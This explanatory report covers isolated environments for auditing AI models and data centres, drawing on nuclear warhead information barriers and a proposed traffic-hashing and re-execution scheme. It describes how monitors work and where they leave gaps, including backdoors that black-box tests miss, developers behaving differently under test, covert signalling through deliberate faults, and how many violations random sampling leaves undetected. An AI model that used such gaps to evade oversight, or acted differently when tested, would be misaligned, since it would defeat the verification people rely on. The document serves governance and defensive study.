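# Air-Gapped Evaluation Environments for Sensitive AI Audits

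## What is an isolated evaluation environment, and who needs one?

An isolated evaluation environment is a computer system, or a sealed room full of them, in which an outside auditor can test an artificial intelligence (AI) model without either side seeing the other's secrets. One side loads its model or records, the other loads its tests, and the machines run an agreed check and output a single result in an agreed format. Designers isolate the machines in one of two ways. An *air gap* physically separates them from every outside network, except for links that the parties deliberately install and monitor. A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, often on an ordinary networked machine, whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Researchers have tried enclaves on real models, but air-gapped rooms for AI audits are so far mainly proposals.

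The *audited party* ("prover" in technical papers) owns the model, data and hardware. The *auditor* ("verifier") asks for the check and must be able to believe the result.

### The two-sided secrecy problem

Suppose a government institute has written 300 questions about the hard steps in making a pathogen more dangerous, to test how many a new model can answer. It cannot publish the questions, because a list of the steps that experts find hard could help someone trying to make such a pathogen. The developer stores the model as a file of *weights*, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

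Today the institute would most likely send its questions through an API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model on the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, but the developer receives every question as readable text. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no logs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found it unclear whether outside evaluators get that option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer honours it. If the questions end up in training data, the next model's score measures memorisation. For this reason, the maintainers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

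The institute also cannot be sure which model it tested through the API, since a developer could answer with one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars monitored the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls whenever the readings did not match the official test. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

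If the developer hands over the model instead, the questions are safe, but the weights sit on someone else's machines, where a single breach could expose them to a rival or a foreign government. For a biology test, the risk is worse than commercial. The institute will want a "helpful-only" version, one without the safety training that makes a model refuse, because it wants to know what the model can do at its most dangerous. A thief who got that copy would have the capability the audit set out to measure.

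Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. Likewise, $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists in one direction when $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, and it is mutual when $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either. They also count assurances as information. The developer doesn't really need to read the biology questions, but it does need to know that the institute is staying within the agreed bounds and guarding what it learns. The obvious way to find out is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions. An environment that gave the developer this assurance without letting it watch would remove that half of the conflict.

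The biology case involves only two secrets. A full audit can touch many more:

| Secret | Holder | What a leak would cost | Why it matters to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Audited party | The whole model | The strongest tests read or alter the model's internals |
| Architecture and training methods | Audited party | Rivals get the efficiency gains for free | They help explain why a behaviour appears |
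| Training data | Audited party | Commercial value, privacy breaches, copyright claims | It helps to tell reasoning from recall |
| Customer traffic | Audited party | Customers' private and business data | It shows what the machines actually did |
| Test questions | Auditor | Hazardous content; future scores lose their meaning | The developer wants proof that the tests stay in bounds |
| Grading code and metrics | Auditor | Developers tune the model to the metric | The developer may dispute a score |
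| The auditor's suspicions | Auditor | Time to hide or tidy up whatever comes next | An honest developer could help the auditor look |

There are real objections to the secrecy in the last row. After the evaluation group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Others want audit methods made public so outsiders can judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues take both points seriously, but answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose methods stay private, and that deeper access to the model would make up for much of the lost collaboration. That seems right for a fixed list of questions. In open-ended probing, where the developer's engineers know best where to look, secrecy probably causes the auditor to miss some findings.

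### What goes in and what comes out

The *disclosure* is the agreed result that leaves the environment. In the biology case, it might be only that the model answered 212 of the 300 questions. Everything else, including the model's answers, stays inside or gets wiped.

That line is meaningful only if the institute knows which model went in. The standard tool for checking this is a *hash*, a short string that a computer derives from a file. In practice, any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. A party that hands over a hash early makes a *commitment*: it has fixed what the file contains without showing it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a commitment lets someone prove that two pieces of data are identical without revealing the data. Suppose the developer gives the institute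 a hash of its weights in March and loads the weights into the environment in June. If the machines inside compute the same hash, the weights have not changed since March. The match does not show that paying customers get the same model; the auditor would need evidence from the servers that customers use to establish that.

Secrets can also leak through *side channels*, which are routes that nobody meant to provide. Examples include the time a job takes, the power it draws and the radio noise a cable gives off, all of which remain when the network is unplugged.

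### Why better audits leak more

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third parties to verify leading developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Deeper access is harder to secure, for a fairly technical reason.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads replies. This can reveal a lot, but evaluators can't test every possible prompt, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Grey-box access adds some internal signals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting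 misses. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal states and its gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights during training. Attacks that work directly on those internals have uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed.

The data that helps an evaluator often also reveals information the developer wants to protect. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees only replies has to ask the question many times to learn this, while one who sees *log-probabilities*, which record how likely the model rates each possible next word, can read the figure directly. But a skilled analyst can also use log-probabilities to work out the model's hidden dimension, a basic fact about its size and design that developers prefer to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator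 with white-box access might recover some of the model's parameters or even the weights.

They nonetheless think companies can manage the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers behind an interface that exposes selected internals, or by having evaluators work on site. Bucknall and colleagues had already objected to proposals of this kind because the tests run on the developer's machines, where the developer can see them. Brundage and colleagues ask for secure evaluation environments that protect both sides, by preventing leaks to the auditor and stopping the audited company from observing or influencing the tests.

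Time is another obstacle. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. An isolated environment that takes a month to set up would not fit a schedule like that.

### Companies and rival states

Most proposals assume one of two relationships between the parties, and the relationship decides how much hardware they need to distrust.

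In the milder case, a government institute or a private auditor checks a company. They can sign nondisclosure agreements and go to court over a breach, and both may be willing to rely on a third company's chip. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small systems outside production.

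Demand for such audits grew quickly in 2026. Illinois will have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, although bills in Congress that would mandate audits nationally had not become law by late November. California enacted two laws in September on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The same month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An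 auditor who tests a model's internals will probably need an isolated environment, while one who checks paperwork against a statute may never need one.

Audits are harder when one state audits a rival. The auditor mostly wants to know whether a data centre has, say, trained a model that an agreement forbids or run a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. The evidence is the data centre's own traffic, which is full of business secrets and customers' data. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and it has damaged inspections before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. Harack and colleagues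 point out that the tradeoff would disappear if a check could demonstrate compliance without revealing anything else.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a design for this case and invites experts to find its faults. Cankaya assumes the worst of both parties. The audited state colludes with all its companies to break the rules unseen, and the auditing state colludes with all of its own to steal weights, code and training data. One assumption makes the problem easier. Each side is a *covert adversary*, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it, so deterrence works when

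$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{cost of getting caught} > \text{expected gain}.$$

The auditor therefore does not have to check everything. If random checks have a one-in-ten chance of catching any single violation, and a cheat needs fifty violations to gain anything, the cheat escapes detection about one time in 200, assuming the checks are independent.

Neither state can assume that a chip has not been compromised. A commercial enclave is only as trustworthy as its maker and supply chain, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust a vendor to resist foreign intelligence services or its own government. Inspection can miss sabotage. Researchers have built sabotaged circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout, and even an electron microscope would struggle to detect the difference. Harack and colleagues agree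 that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

Harack and colleagues still consider the enclave features on existing AI chips one workable option, provided that both states inspect and continuously monitor the hardware. They would run the sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. Cankaya would instead keep confidential data inside the audited state's own facility and use no chip that both sides must trust. Each state would bring its own *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software it relies on for its own security, and the two sets of machines would check each other's results. The only parts that both states would have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

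## What did nuclear weapons inspections learn about releasing only the answer?

Nuclear weapons inspectors faced the two-sided secrecy problem decades before AI auditors did. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle some of its warheads and presents a sealed container. An inspector from a rival state has to confirm that the container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. The host state, which is the audited party here, has to keep the inspector from learning anything about the warhead's design.

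Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, which a detector can measure from outside the container. The detector sorts the rays by energy into a *spectrum*, from which an expert can identify the materials inside. Inspectors already use radiation measurements openly on nuclear waste and spent reactor fuel, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) note in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. But the warhead spectrum that would convince an inspector also contains classified information.

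Weapons laboratories responded with the *information barrier*, a system of equipment and procedures that measures the object, analyses the data out of sight and displays only an agreed answer, such as a pass or fail light. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, says that the inspector must be sure the displayed result is authentic and the host must be sure nothing sensitive gets out. MacArthur and colleagues add that a barrier that hides everything from the inspector also hides any evidence that the host is telling the truth, so it has to release some information.

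Designers can reduce a spectrum to a yes or no in two ways. An *attribute* test checks a property of the object against a threshold, such as an agreed minimum mass of plutonium. A *template* test compares the spectrum with one recorded earlier from a warhead of the same type. Attribute tests are simpler to agree on, but a plain lump of the right plutonium might pass. Template tests are harder to cheat, provided that the first warhead was genuine. Inspectors can be more confident that it was if they record the template from a warhead that has just come off its missile, because a state is unlikely to keep dummies on its missiles.

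### Machines built for inspection

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built one of the first information barriers in the early 1990s. Its Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) connected a commercial germanium gamma-ray detector to a custom-built computer and gave the inspector only a go or no-go result. According to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), the designers made CIVET trustworthy mostly by leaving things out. It had no operating system and none of the built-in start-up code found in ordinary PCs. Its processor, an 80186, was an old, simple chip whose complete specification, down to the metal patterns on the silicon, was open to inspection.

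All of CIVET's memory sat on four removable cards:

- The program card held the software, which the machine itself could not alter.
- The security card came from the inspector and held error-detection data for every word of the agreed program. The processor checked each word against this data before running it, and halted at any mismatch.
- The template card belonged to the host. Reading it required unscrambling data from the inspector's security card.
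- The working-memory card held the measured spectrum and lost its contents when the power went off.

Brookhaven wrote the software, but Vanier and colleagues wanted the host and the inspector to compile the agreed source code separately and compare the resulting programs byte by byte. *Building a Dedicated Information Barrier System for Warhead and Sensitive Item Verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that American teams used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in government exercises.

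Russian specialists then reviewed the design, first as a guard protecting secrets and then as a "violator" trying to steal them or fake a result. As violators, they considered memory chips disguised as capacitors, transmitters hidden in the detector, and a concealed radiation source shining through the floor. They also considered software that gives a false pass when it detects a secret trigger, such as a radioactive label on the container, much as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Their countermeasures include having everyone change into special clothing and hand over glasses, rings and hearing aids for checking, and having a technician measure the voltage with the power off to find hidden batteries. The reviewers still listed unintended circuits in the computer as a possible weak point that needed more work, even though the machine was designed for inspection.

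Sandia National Laboratories took the template approach further. One of its instruments had confirmed the identity of plutonium warhead cores at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas since 1994, and a 1997 demonstration showed that template matching could work without revealing classified data. That demonstration used a laptop, which is hard to inspect. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes TRIS, which replaced the laptop with two small computers in a welded steel can. The "red" computer handled the classified spectrum and the "black" one communicated with the operator. Each computer had three commercial boards and three custom boards from Sandia.

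A steel plate about a centimetre thick separated the two computers, which exchanged signals as light through pinholes. During a measurement, only whole-number codes could pass. The operator's keypad sent the red side a code for the function to run, and the red side returned a code that selected one of the messages already stored on the black side. Hashes and cryptographic keys also had to cross the plate, but only before the red computer had read anything classified.

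TRIS reduced each spectrum to 17 energy bands, although Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the number as 16. It then measured the distance between the object and the template with a reduced chi-square, which in its standard form is

$$\chi_r^2 = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\frac{(m_i - t_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

$m_i$ and $t_i$ are the radiation counts in band $i$ for the object and the template, with the background subtracted. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ covers counting noise and the normal differences between warheads of one type, and the number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$, is close to the number of bands. A value near 1 means the gaps between the object and the template are about as large as chance would produce. TRIS confirmed the object if the value was below 4, so typical gaps could be up to about twice that size.

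The host supplied the whole machine, so the inspector needed ways to check it. The inspector could type in any number, and each computer would combine it with its entire software to produce a hash. This had to match the hash from an identical machine whose software was known to be correct. Both sides also contributed random numbers to the key that signed each template, so neither could work out the key alone and forge a template later. A scanner read the random crystal pattern in the can's welds as a fingerprint, to show that nobody had opened the can.

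Even so, Sandia's engineers later found gaps in the original TRIS. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) reports that one programmable chip held data that the hash check did not cover, and that the unit for sorting gamma rays by energy sat outside the sealed can. The team moved that unit inside and wrote a procedure for reading back the chip's contents, which was awkward because the data's layout changed from one address to the next. In the laboratory, the new prototype confirmed the spectrum of a test source, though the team suspected a fault in its high-voltage boards.

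Inspecting the can also involved a tradeoff between speed and sensitivity. The weld scanner took about 20 minutes but found every hole the team had drilled and repaired in a test case, including those a sixteenth of an inch wide. A faster method, which heats the surface with a flash and films it cooling, took seconds but missed the smallest defect. In *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) present a third version of the system, which puts the red and black computers in separate cans and turns the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

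Britain and Norway tried to build an information barrier together. Only Britain has nuclear weapons, so the host and the inspector started with different knowledge. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation that took part, says the partners kept the exchange unclassified and worked on information barriers and *managed access*, which means letting inspectors into a sensitive site under restrictions. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported after three years of collaboration that VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, observed the work independently. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes the barrier as an automated gamma-ray detector that checks whether plutonium-239 is present and whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 fits a weapon. Weapon-grade plutonium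 contains little plutonium-240.

Researchers at Princeton looked for a processor that nobody would have had a reason to sabotage. They based an information barrier on the 6502, a 1975 chip also used in the Apple II home computer, and stored sensitive data only on punched cards. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, argues that old hardware greatly reduces the fear of backdoors because its designers never imagined that anyone would use it for sensitive measurements. This is a good argument about the chip's design, but it doesn't rule out a modern counterfeit in an old package, so an inspector would still have to examine the actual chip.

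Princeton also built a template-matching device with modern parts, the IBX, and tested it in Nevada on kilogram quantities of special nuclear material, the kind that can fuel a bomb. *Nuclear warhead verification*, an account on the website of Red Pitaya, a company that makes measurement boards, reports that the IBX could detect small differences between spectra. The team called the results "very encouraging". The tests demonstrated the measurement but did not show that the device could resist an attacker. The team hoped that other experts would use the device to look for weaknesses in its hardware and software.

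### Who inspects the machine last?

Arms-control specialists have separate names for the two assurances a barrier must give. *Authentication* gives the inspector confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the object, and *certification* satisfies the host that the machine will not release anything sensitive.

MacArthur and colleagues compared a list of design principles for meeting the host's needs with one for meeting the inspector's. The lists were nearly identical, because both sides want simple parts, open designs, full documentation and no unexplained components. They differ mostly in emphasis. The host cares more about what a broken machine might reveal, while the inspector cares more about tamper-evident seals, since the machine sits in the host's building.

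The host and the inspector each want to be the last to examine the machine in private. Otherwise, the inspector can't rule out that the host altered it to show a pass, and the host can't rule out that the inspector hid a recorder in it. Earlier missile treaties mostly avoided this problem because inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. Inspectors could not do that with TRIS because the spectra were classified, and Seager and colleagues acknowledge that host-supplied equipment makes it harder to convince the inspector.

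MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around the problem. The two sides design the machine together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. The host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The spares stay under joint seal, and both sides test the chosen machine together before using it. The host knows it has certified whichever copy the inspector uses, and the inspector never needs to examine that copy in private.

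Suppose there are five copies and the inspector takes one home. A host that secretly alters two of them has a 40 percent chance that the inspector dismantles an altered copy. Its chance of having an altered copy used while a clean one goes home is

$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} = 30\%$$

No other number of altered copies gives better odds than that. The calculation assumes that dismantling a machine reveals any alteration, but sabotage inside the silicon could go undetected. It also assumes that nobody swaps a copy after the draw, so both sides have to watch the machines continuously.

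Testers normally check a detector by placing an unknown radioactive source in front of it and seeing whether it identifies the source. That is difficult in the joint test because the realistic sources are kilograms of bomb material that belong to the host, so the host would know which one was in place. MacArthur and colleagues suggest feeding in artificial pulses instead, but that would leave the detector itself untested. They knew of no thorough study of which tests a host could allow. They also point out that AVNG, a US–Russian barrier project, explored joint development without fully achieving it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, a later paper by Sandia researchers, suggests another way to divide control.

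Their procedure also assumes that both states want the agreement to succeed. Either state can veto a design, and a host that abuses its position will be the inspector on the return visit. Cankaya does not rely on such goodwill between the parties to an AI agreement.

### Keeping the secret out of the machine

Another group of researchers tried to avoid recording the secret in the first place. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure that convinces someone of a claim without conveying anything else, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Neutrons pass through the object and strike an array of detectors. If a genuine warhead would produce $n_i$ counts in detector $i$, the host secretly loads that detector beforehand with $N - n_i$ counts. After the exposure, a genuine warhead gives

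$$(N - n_i) + n_i = N$$

in every detector, apart from random noise. Both sides already know $N$, so the inspector sees a uniform pattern and learns nothing about the design.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake warhead instead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the object in question. A set tailored to the fake has a one-in-two chance of being used on the reference warhead, where it would give an uneven pattern. With fresh detectors each time, the host has about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection in all five of five rounds.

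Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a different physical method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). The host places a foil of secret composition in the measurement path. The detector records the combined effect of the warhead and the foil, which the inspector cannot separate. Two identical warheads measured with the same foil still produce matching signals. MIT's Areg Danagoulian explained the appeal of this approach in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*: "You can hack electronics, but you can't hack physics." A later MIT experiment successfully tested a related method that uses neutron beams and a filter that physically encrypts the data, according to I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*.

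These methods ease the argument over the last private look. If the signal is already scrambled when it reaches the detector, the host has much less reason to worry about what the detector stores, so the inspector can bring one they trust. Preloaded detectors still contain the secret, so the host has to guard them. Sandia's CONFIDANTE system avoids preloading. Peter Marleau of Sandia told R&D World that the inspector can measure in real time without access to design data. Danagoulian's slogan goes a little too far, though, because the inspector must still be sure that the reference warhead was real and that the same foil was in place both times.

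The interest in physics partly reflects how little confidence specialists have in electronics. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". According to Cankaya, three decades of work failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal single-purpose chips. The history of TRIS also gives reason for doubt, since even its designers had left a chip outside their main software check.

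### What carries over to AI audits

AI audits can restrict output in the same way. The black side of TRIS could display only messages written in advance, and an auditor and a developer could agree on a similar list before a test begins. They could also design the environment together. Random selection should work at least as well for them, because an auditor can buy, take apart and replace commercial servers more easily than a custom radiation detector.

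AI auditors have a better template than warhead inspectors did. TRIS needed a tolerance because two warheads of the same type differ slightly, whereas a hash shows whether two weight files are exactly the same. But a match only establishes which model is in the environment. To find out whether that model can help someone make a pathogen, auditors have to run it, and they have no reference recording of the right answer to compare the results with.

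An AI auditor needs far more computing power than any warhead inspector did. TRIS, a warhead inspection system, compared two lists of 17 numbers by a fixed rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the verification problem for AI as identifying which models, data and code a party used, so that the desired tests can be run on them. Those tests will change as models and rules do, which is one reason to make the environment programmable. Cankaya also wants it to be programmable so that auditors can re-examine old records with newer software, since a cheat would then have to anticipate detection methods that nobody has invented yet.

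*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a programmable barrier that its users can adapt. But each new program needs its own authentication and certification, and an AI audit would run its programs on processors vastly more complex than an 80186 or a 6502. Physical zero-knowledge methods don't directly solve this problem, because they test an object in a beam and the auditor needs to test a computation. This is one reason Cankaya's design does not use a computer that both sides must trust.

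## How does an audit run, from request to released result?

Cankaya's 2026 working paper contains the most detailed published procedure for auditing a rival state's data centre. The paper is a draft, and nobody has built the system it describes. The procedure begins with all the equipment in place, and the paper does not cover how the two states would install it securely.

Suppose a customer asks a model in the audited data centre to summarise a contract. The two states have agreed that the data centre may run only models on an approved list and may not use them for certain purposes, such as fraud. The auditor wants to know whether this request, and billions of others, followed those rules. The audited party doesn't want the auditor to read the contract or obtain the model.

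Cankaya splits the work into two stages. First, devices on the data centre's cables hash all the traffic as it passes. Later, the auditor picks some of those hashes at random, and an isolated environment checks the corresponding records. The devices can stay very simple because all the difficult analysis happens in the isolated environment.

### Recording the traffic

The customer's request reaches the servers through a *network tap*, a device that copies whatever passes along a cable. Taps are ordinary technology, and Germany's main stock exchange uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic. An exchange can let its own taps keep the data they copy, but an AI auditor has to rely on taps installed where the other side keeps its secrets, so those taps send out only hashes.

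A tap divides the whole stream into groups of network packets and computes a hash for each group. The stream includes the customer's request along with other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' remote logins. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to have one fixed function, with no software for an attacker to exploit.

Each hash is a commitment, so the audited party cannot substitute a different record later. The audited party also receives a copy of every hash through a splitter in the optical fibre, and checks it against a hash computed from its own copy of the traffic. If the tap sent the auditor anything extra, the audited party would notice. A timestamp could hide a message in its last few digits, so the tap sends no timestamps, and both sides record when each hash arrives.

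The commitment has to come before the auditor's random choice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which deals with audits of secret AI benchmarks, lists backdating as one of the two main attacks on such a scheme. A party that knew which records the auditor would pick could prepare clean ones and claim to have committed to them earlier. The taps make backdating difficult because the hashes go out while the traffic is flowing.

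The audited party must store the original traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a *manifest*, a record of what it claims each stretch of traffic contains. The private version includes the details needed to repeat each computation. A public version might tell the auditor only that one range of hashes covers a reply to a customer and another covers a file download. Without these labels, the auditor would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete request. The auditor doesn't have to trust the labels, because the isolated environment checks them against the traffic. But the auditor should still sample every category, or the audited party could hide forbidden requests by labeling them as file downloads.

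*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tap in more detail. The tap would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so the hashes cover readable data. If traffic stays encrypted beyond that point, the audited party would store the keys with the records. The paper acknowledges that the design still needs practical testing. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. The paper argues that purpose-built hardware could keep up, since other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at that speed.

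#### What the taps miss

The taps record only what crosses the cable, so they would not detect a hidden computation whose results never left the building. Cankaya and colleagues mainly aim to stop the results of hidden computations from getting out unnoticed. That requires guards and sensors to close every other route. It also requires the auditor to know that the data centre exists, which they treat as a separate problem.

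An auditor could also look for hidden work in other ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Cankaya suggests an optional memory test. The auditor fills the memory of a group of machines with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back by a deadline. If the machines return them in time, they have no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes and interrupt their normal work, so the auditor could not run the test constantly.

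Training is harder to record than customer requests because chips exchange far more data during training. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from a single tap inside a computing cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Cankaya avoids this for customer requests by tapping only the outer connection of each group of a few hundred chips. To cover training, the parties would have to tap the outer connections of a much larger cluster, possibly the whole training system, or record random samples of the internal traffic.

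#### How long to keep the records

A company that promises customers zero data retention also cannot keep every prompt for a later audit. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could store their own records and submit them on request, or that the company could delete records after a few days if no discrepancies appear. But early deletion would stop the auditor from re-examining old records with newer software.

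Another option is to store only a random sample. The audited party must not be able to influence which records it keeps. If the rule were to keep every record whose hash falls within a certain range, a dishonest party could make tiny changes to an image in a request until the hash fell outside it. Baker and colleagues think it would be more practical for the auditor to choose from the hashes without seeing what they represent.

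### Checking a sample

Weeks later, the auditor's random draw happens to include the hashes that cover the contract request. The auditor sends this challenge into the isolated environment over a link that carries data in only one direction. The check then has five steps:

1. The audited party loads the traffic behind the hashes, the matching manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation.
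2. The machines inside reassemble the request and reply, and check them against the hashes and the manifest.
3. They re-execute the computation by running the declared model on the same request, to see if it produces the same reply.
4. They screen the result against the rules. This includes checking that the model is on the approved list and looking for signs of a banned use.
5. Each side's machines do this work separately and then compare their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the environment releases the disclosure.

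If the request passes, the disclosure might contain only the hashes that the auditor challenged. If it breaks a rule, the disclosure could point to the hashes of the suspicious records. The auditor cannot read the contract in either case.

Re-execution is necessary because a matching hash shows only that the reply is the one that left the data centre, not which model generated it. The audited party could run a forbidden model and list an approved one in the manifest, but to pass the check, the approved model would have to produce the same reply when the environment ran it.

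This test works best if re-execution is exact. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally a different word in the reply. Cankaya therefore proposes that the audited party record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya argues that with these details the environment can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware, and has demonstrated this on a small model with about 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed.

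The rule about approved models is easy to apply once the environment has confirmed which weights produced the reply. Deciding whether a request served a banned purpose takes judgement. Cankaya would let the environment run any screening program for this, including an AI model used as an inspector, but doesn't prescribe a method.

Three outcomes stop the process early, and they have different implications:

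- **The record is missing or doesn't match its hash.** The audited party has failed the challenge outright, because it was responsible for keeping the record.
- **Re-execution gives a different reply.** The audited party may have lied about the model or the settings, but a technical fault could also explain the difference. The parties have to investigate.
- **The two sides' machines disagree.** Nothing leaves the environment, and the parties investigate the disagreement. The fault could lie with either side's machines, so this outcome is not in itself evidence that the audited party cheated.

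A stopped check can still give the auditor some information. If the auditor's machine is malicious, it could fail on purpose to signal the answer to a yes-or-no question about the data. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share $p$ of all requests break the rules, and the auditor checks $n$ requests at random. Each check has a probability of $1-p$ of landing on an innocent request, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

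$$P(\text{detect}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1 percent of requests break the rules, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. So if all 300 checks find no violations, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of requests break the rules. With 3,000 checks and no violations, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. At this confidence level, the limit is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks.

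| Checks | Highest violating share if all are clean (95% confidence) | Chance of detection if 0.1% of requests violate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of requests, so an auditor needs no more checks to limit the violating share of a billion requests than of a million. This is why Cankaya expects random checks to become useful once the auditor can run hundreds or thousands of them per audit period.

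However, a tiny share of an enormous number can still be large. Cankaya considers a group of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the auditor makes about 11,000 checks, or one for every 1.6 million requests, and all of them are clean, the violating share is below 0.028 percent at 95 percent confidence. That still leaves room for about 4.8 million violations a day:

$$0.00028 \times 17{,}000{,}000{,}000 \approx 4{,}800{,}000$$

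Whether this is good enough depends on the rule. It would probably be enough to show that a data centre is not devoting much of its capacity to an unapproved model. It would give little assurance that a model is not helping someone make a pathogen, because a few hundred requests might be enough to provide that help.

Repeated audits are better at catching long-running cheating. Suppose a cheat makes 50,000 forbidden requests every day in the same data centre. One day's 11,000 checks would have only about a 3 percent chance of catching any of them. The chance rises to about 62 percent after 30 days and almost 100 percent after a year. A cheat who needs only one day would usually escape, so deterrence would depend on a very heavy penalty.

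The auditor could also re-execute individual steps of a language model's reply, each of which adds a word or part of a word. This takes less computation than re-executing whole replies, so the auditor could run more checks. These checks would help to show which model was running, but a single word would usually reveal little about what the customer was trying to do.

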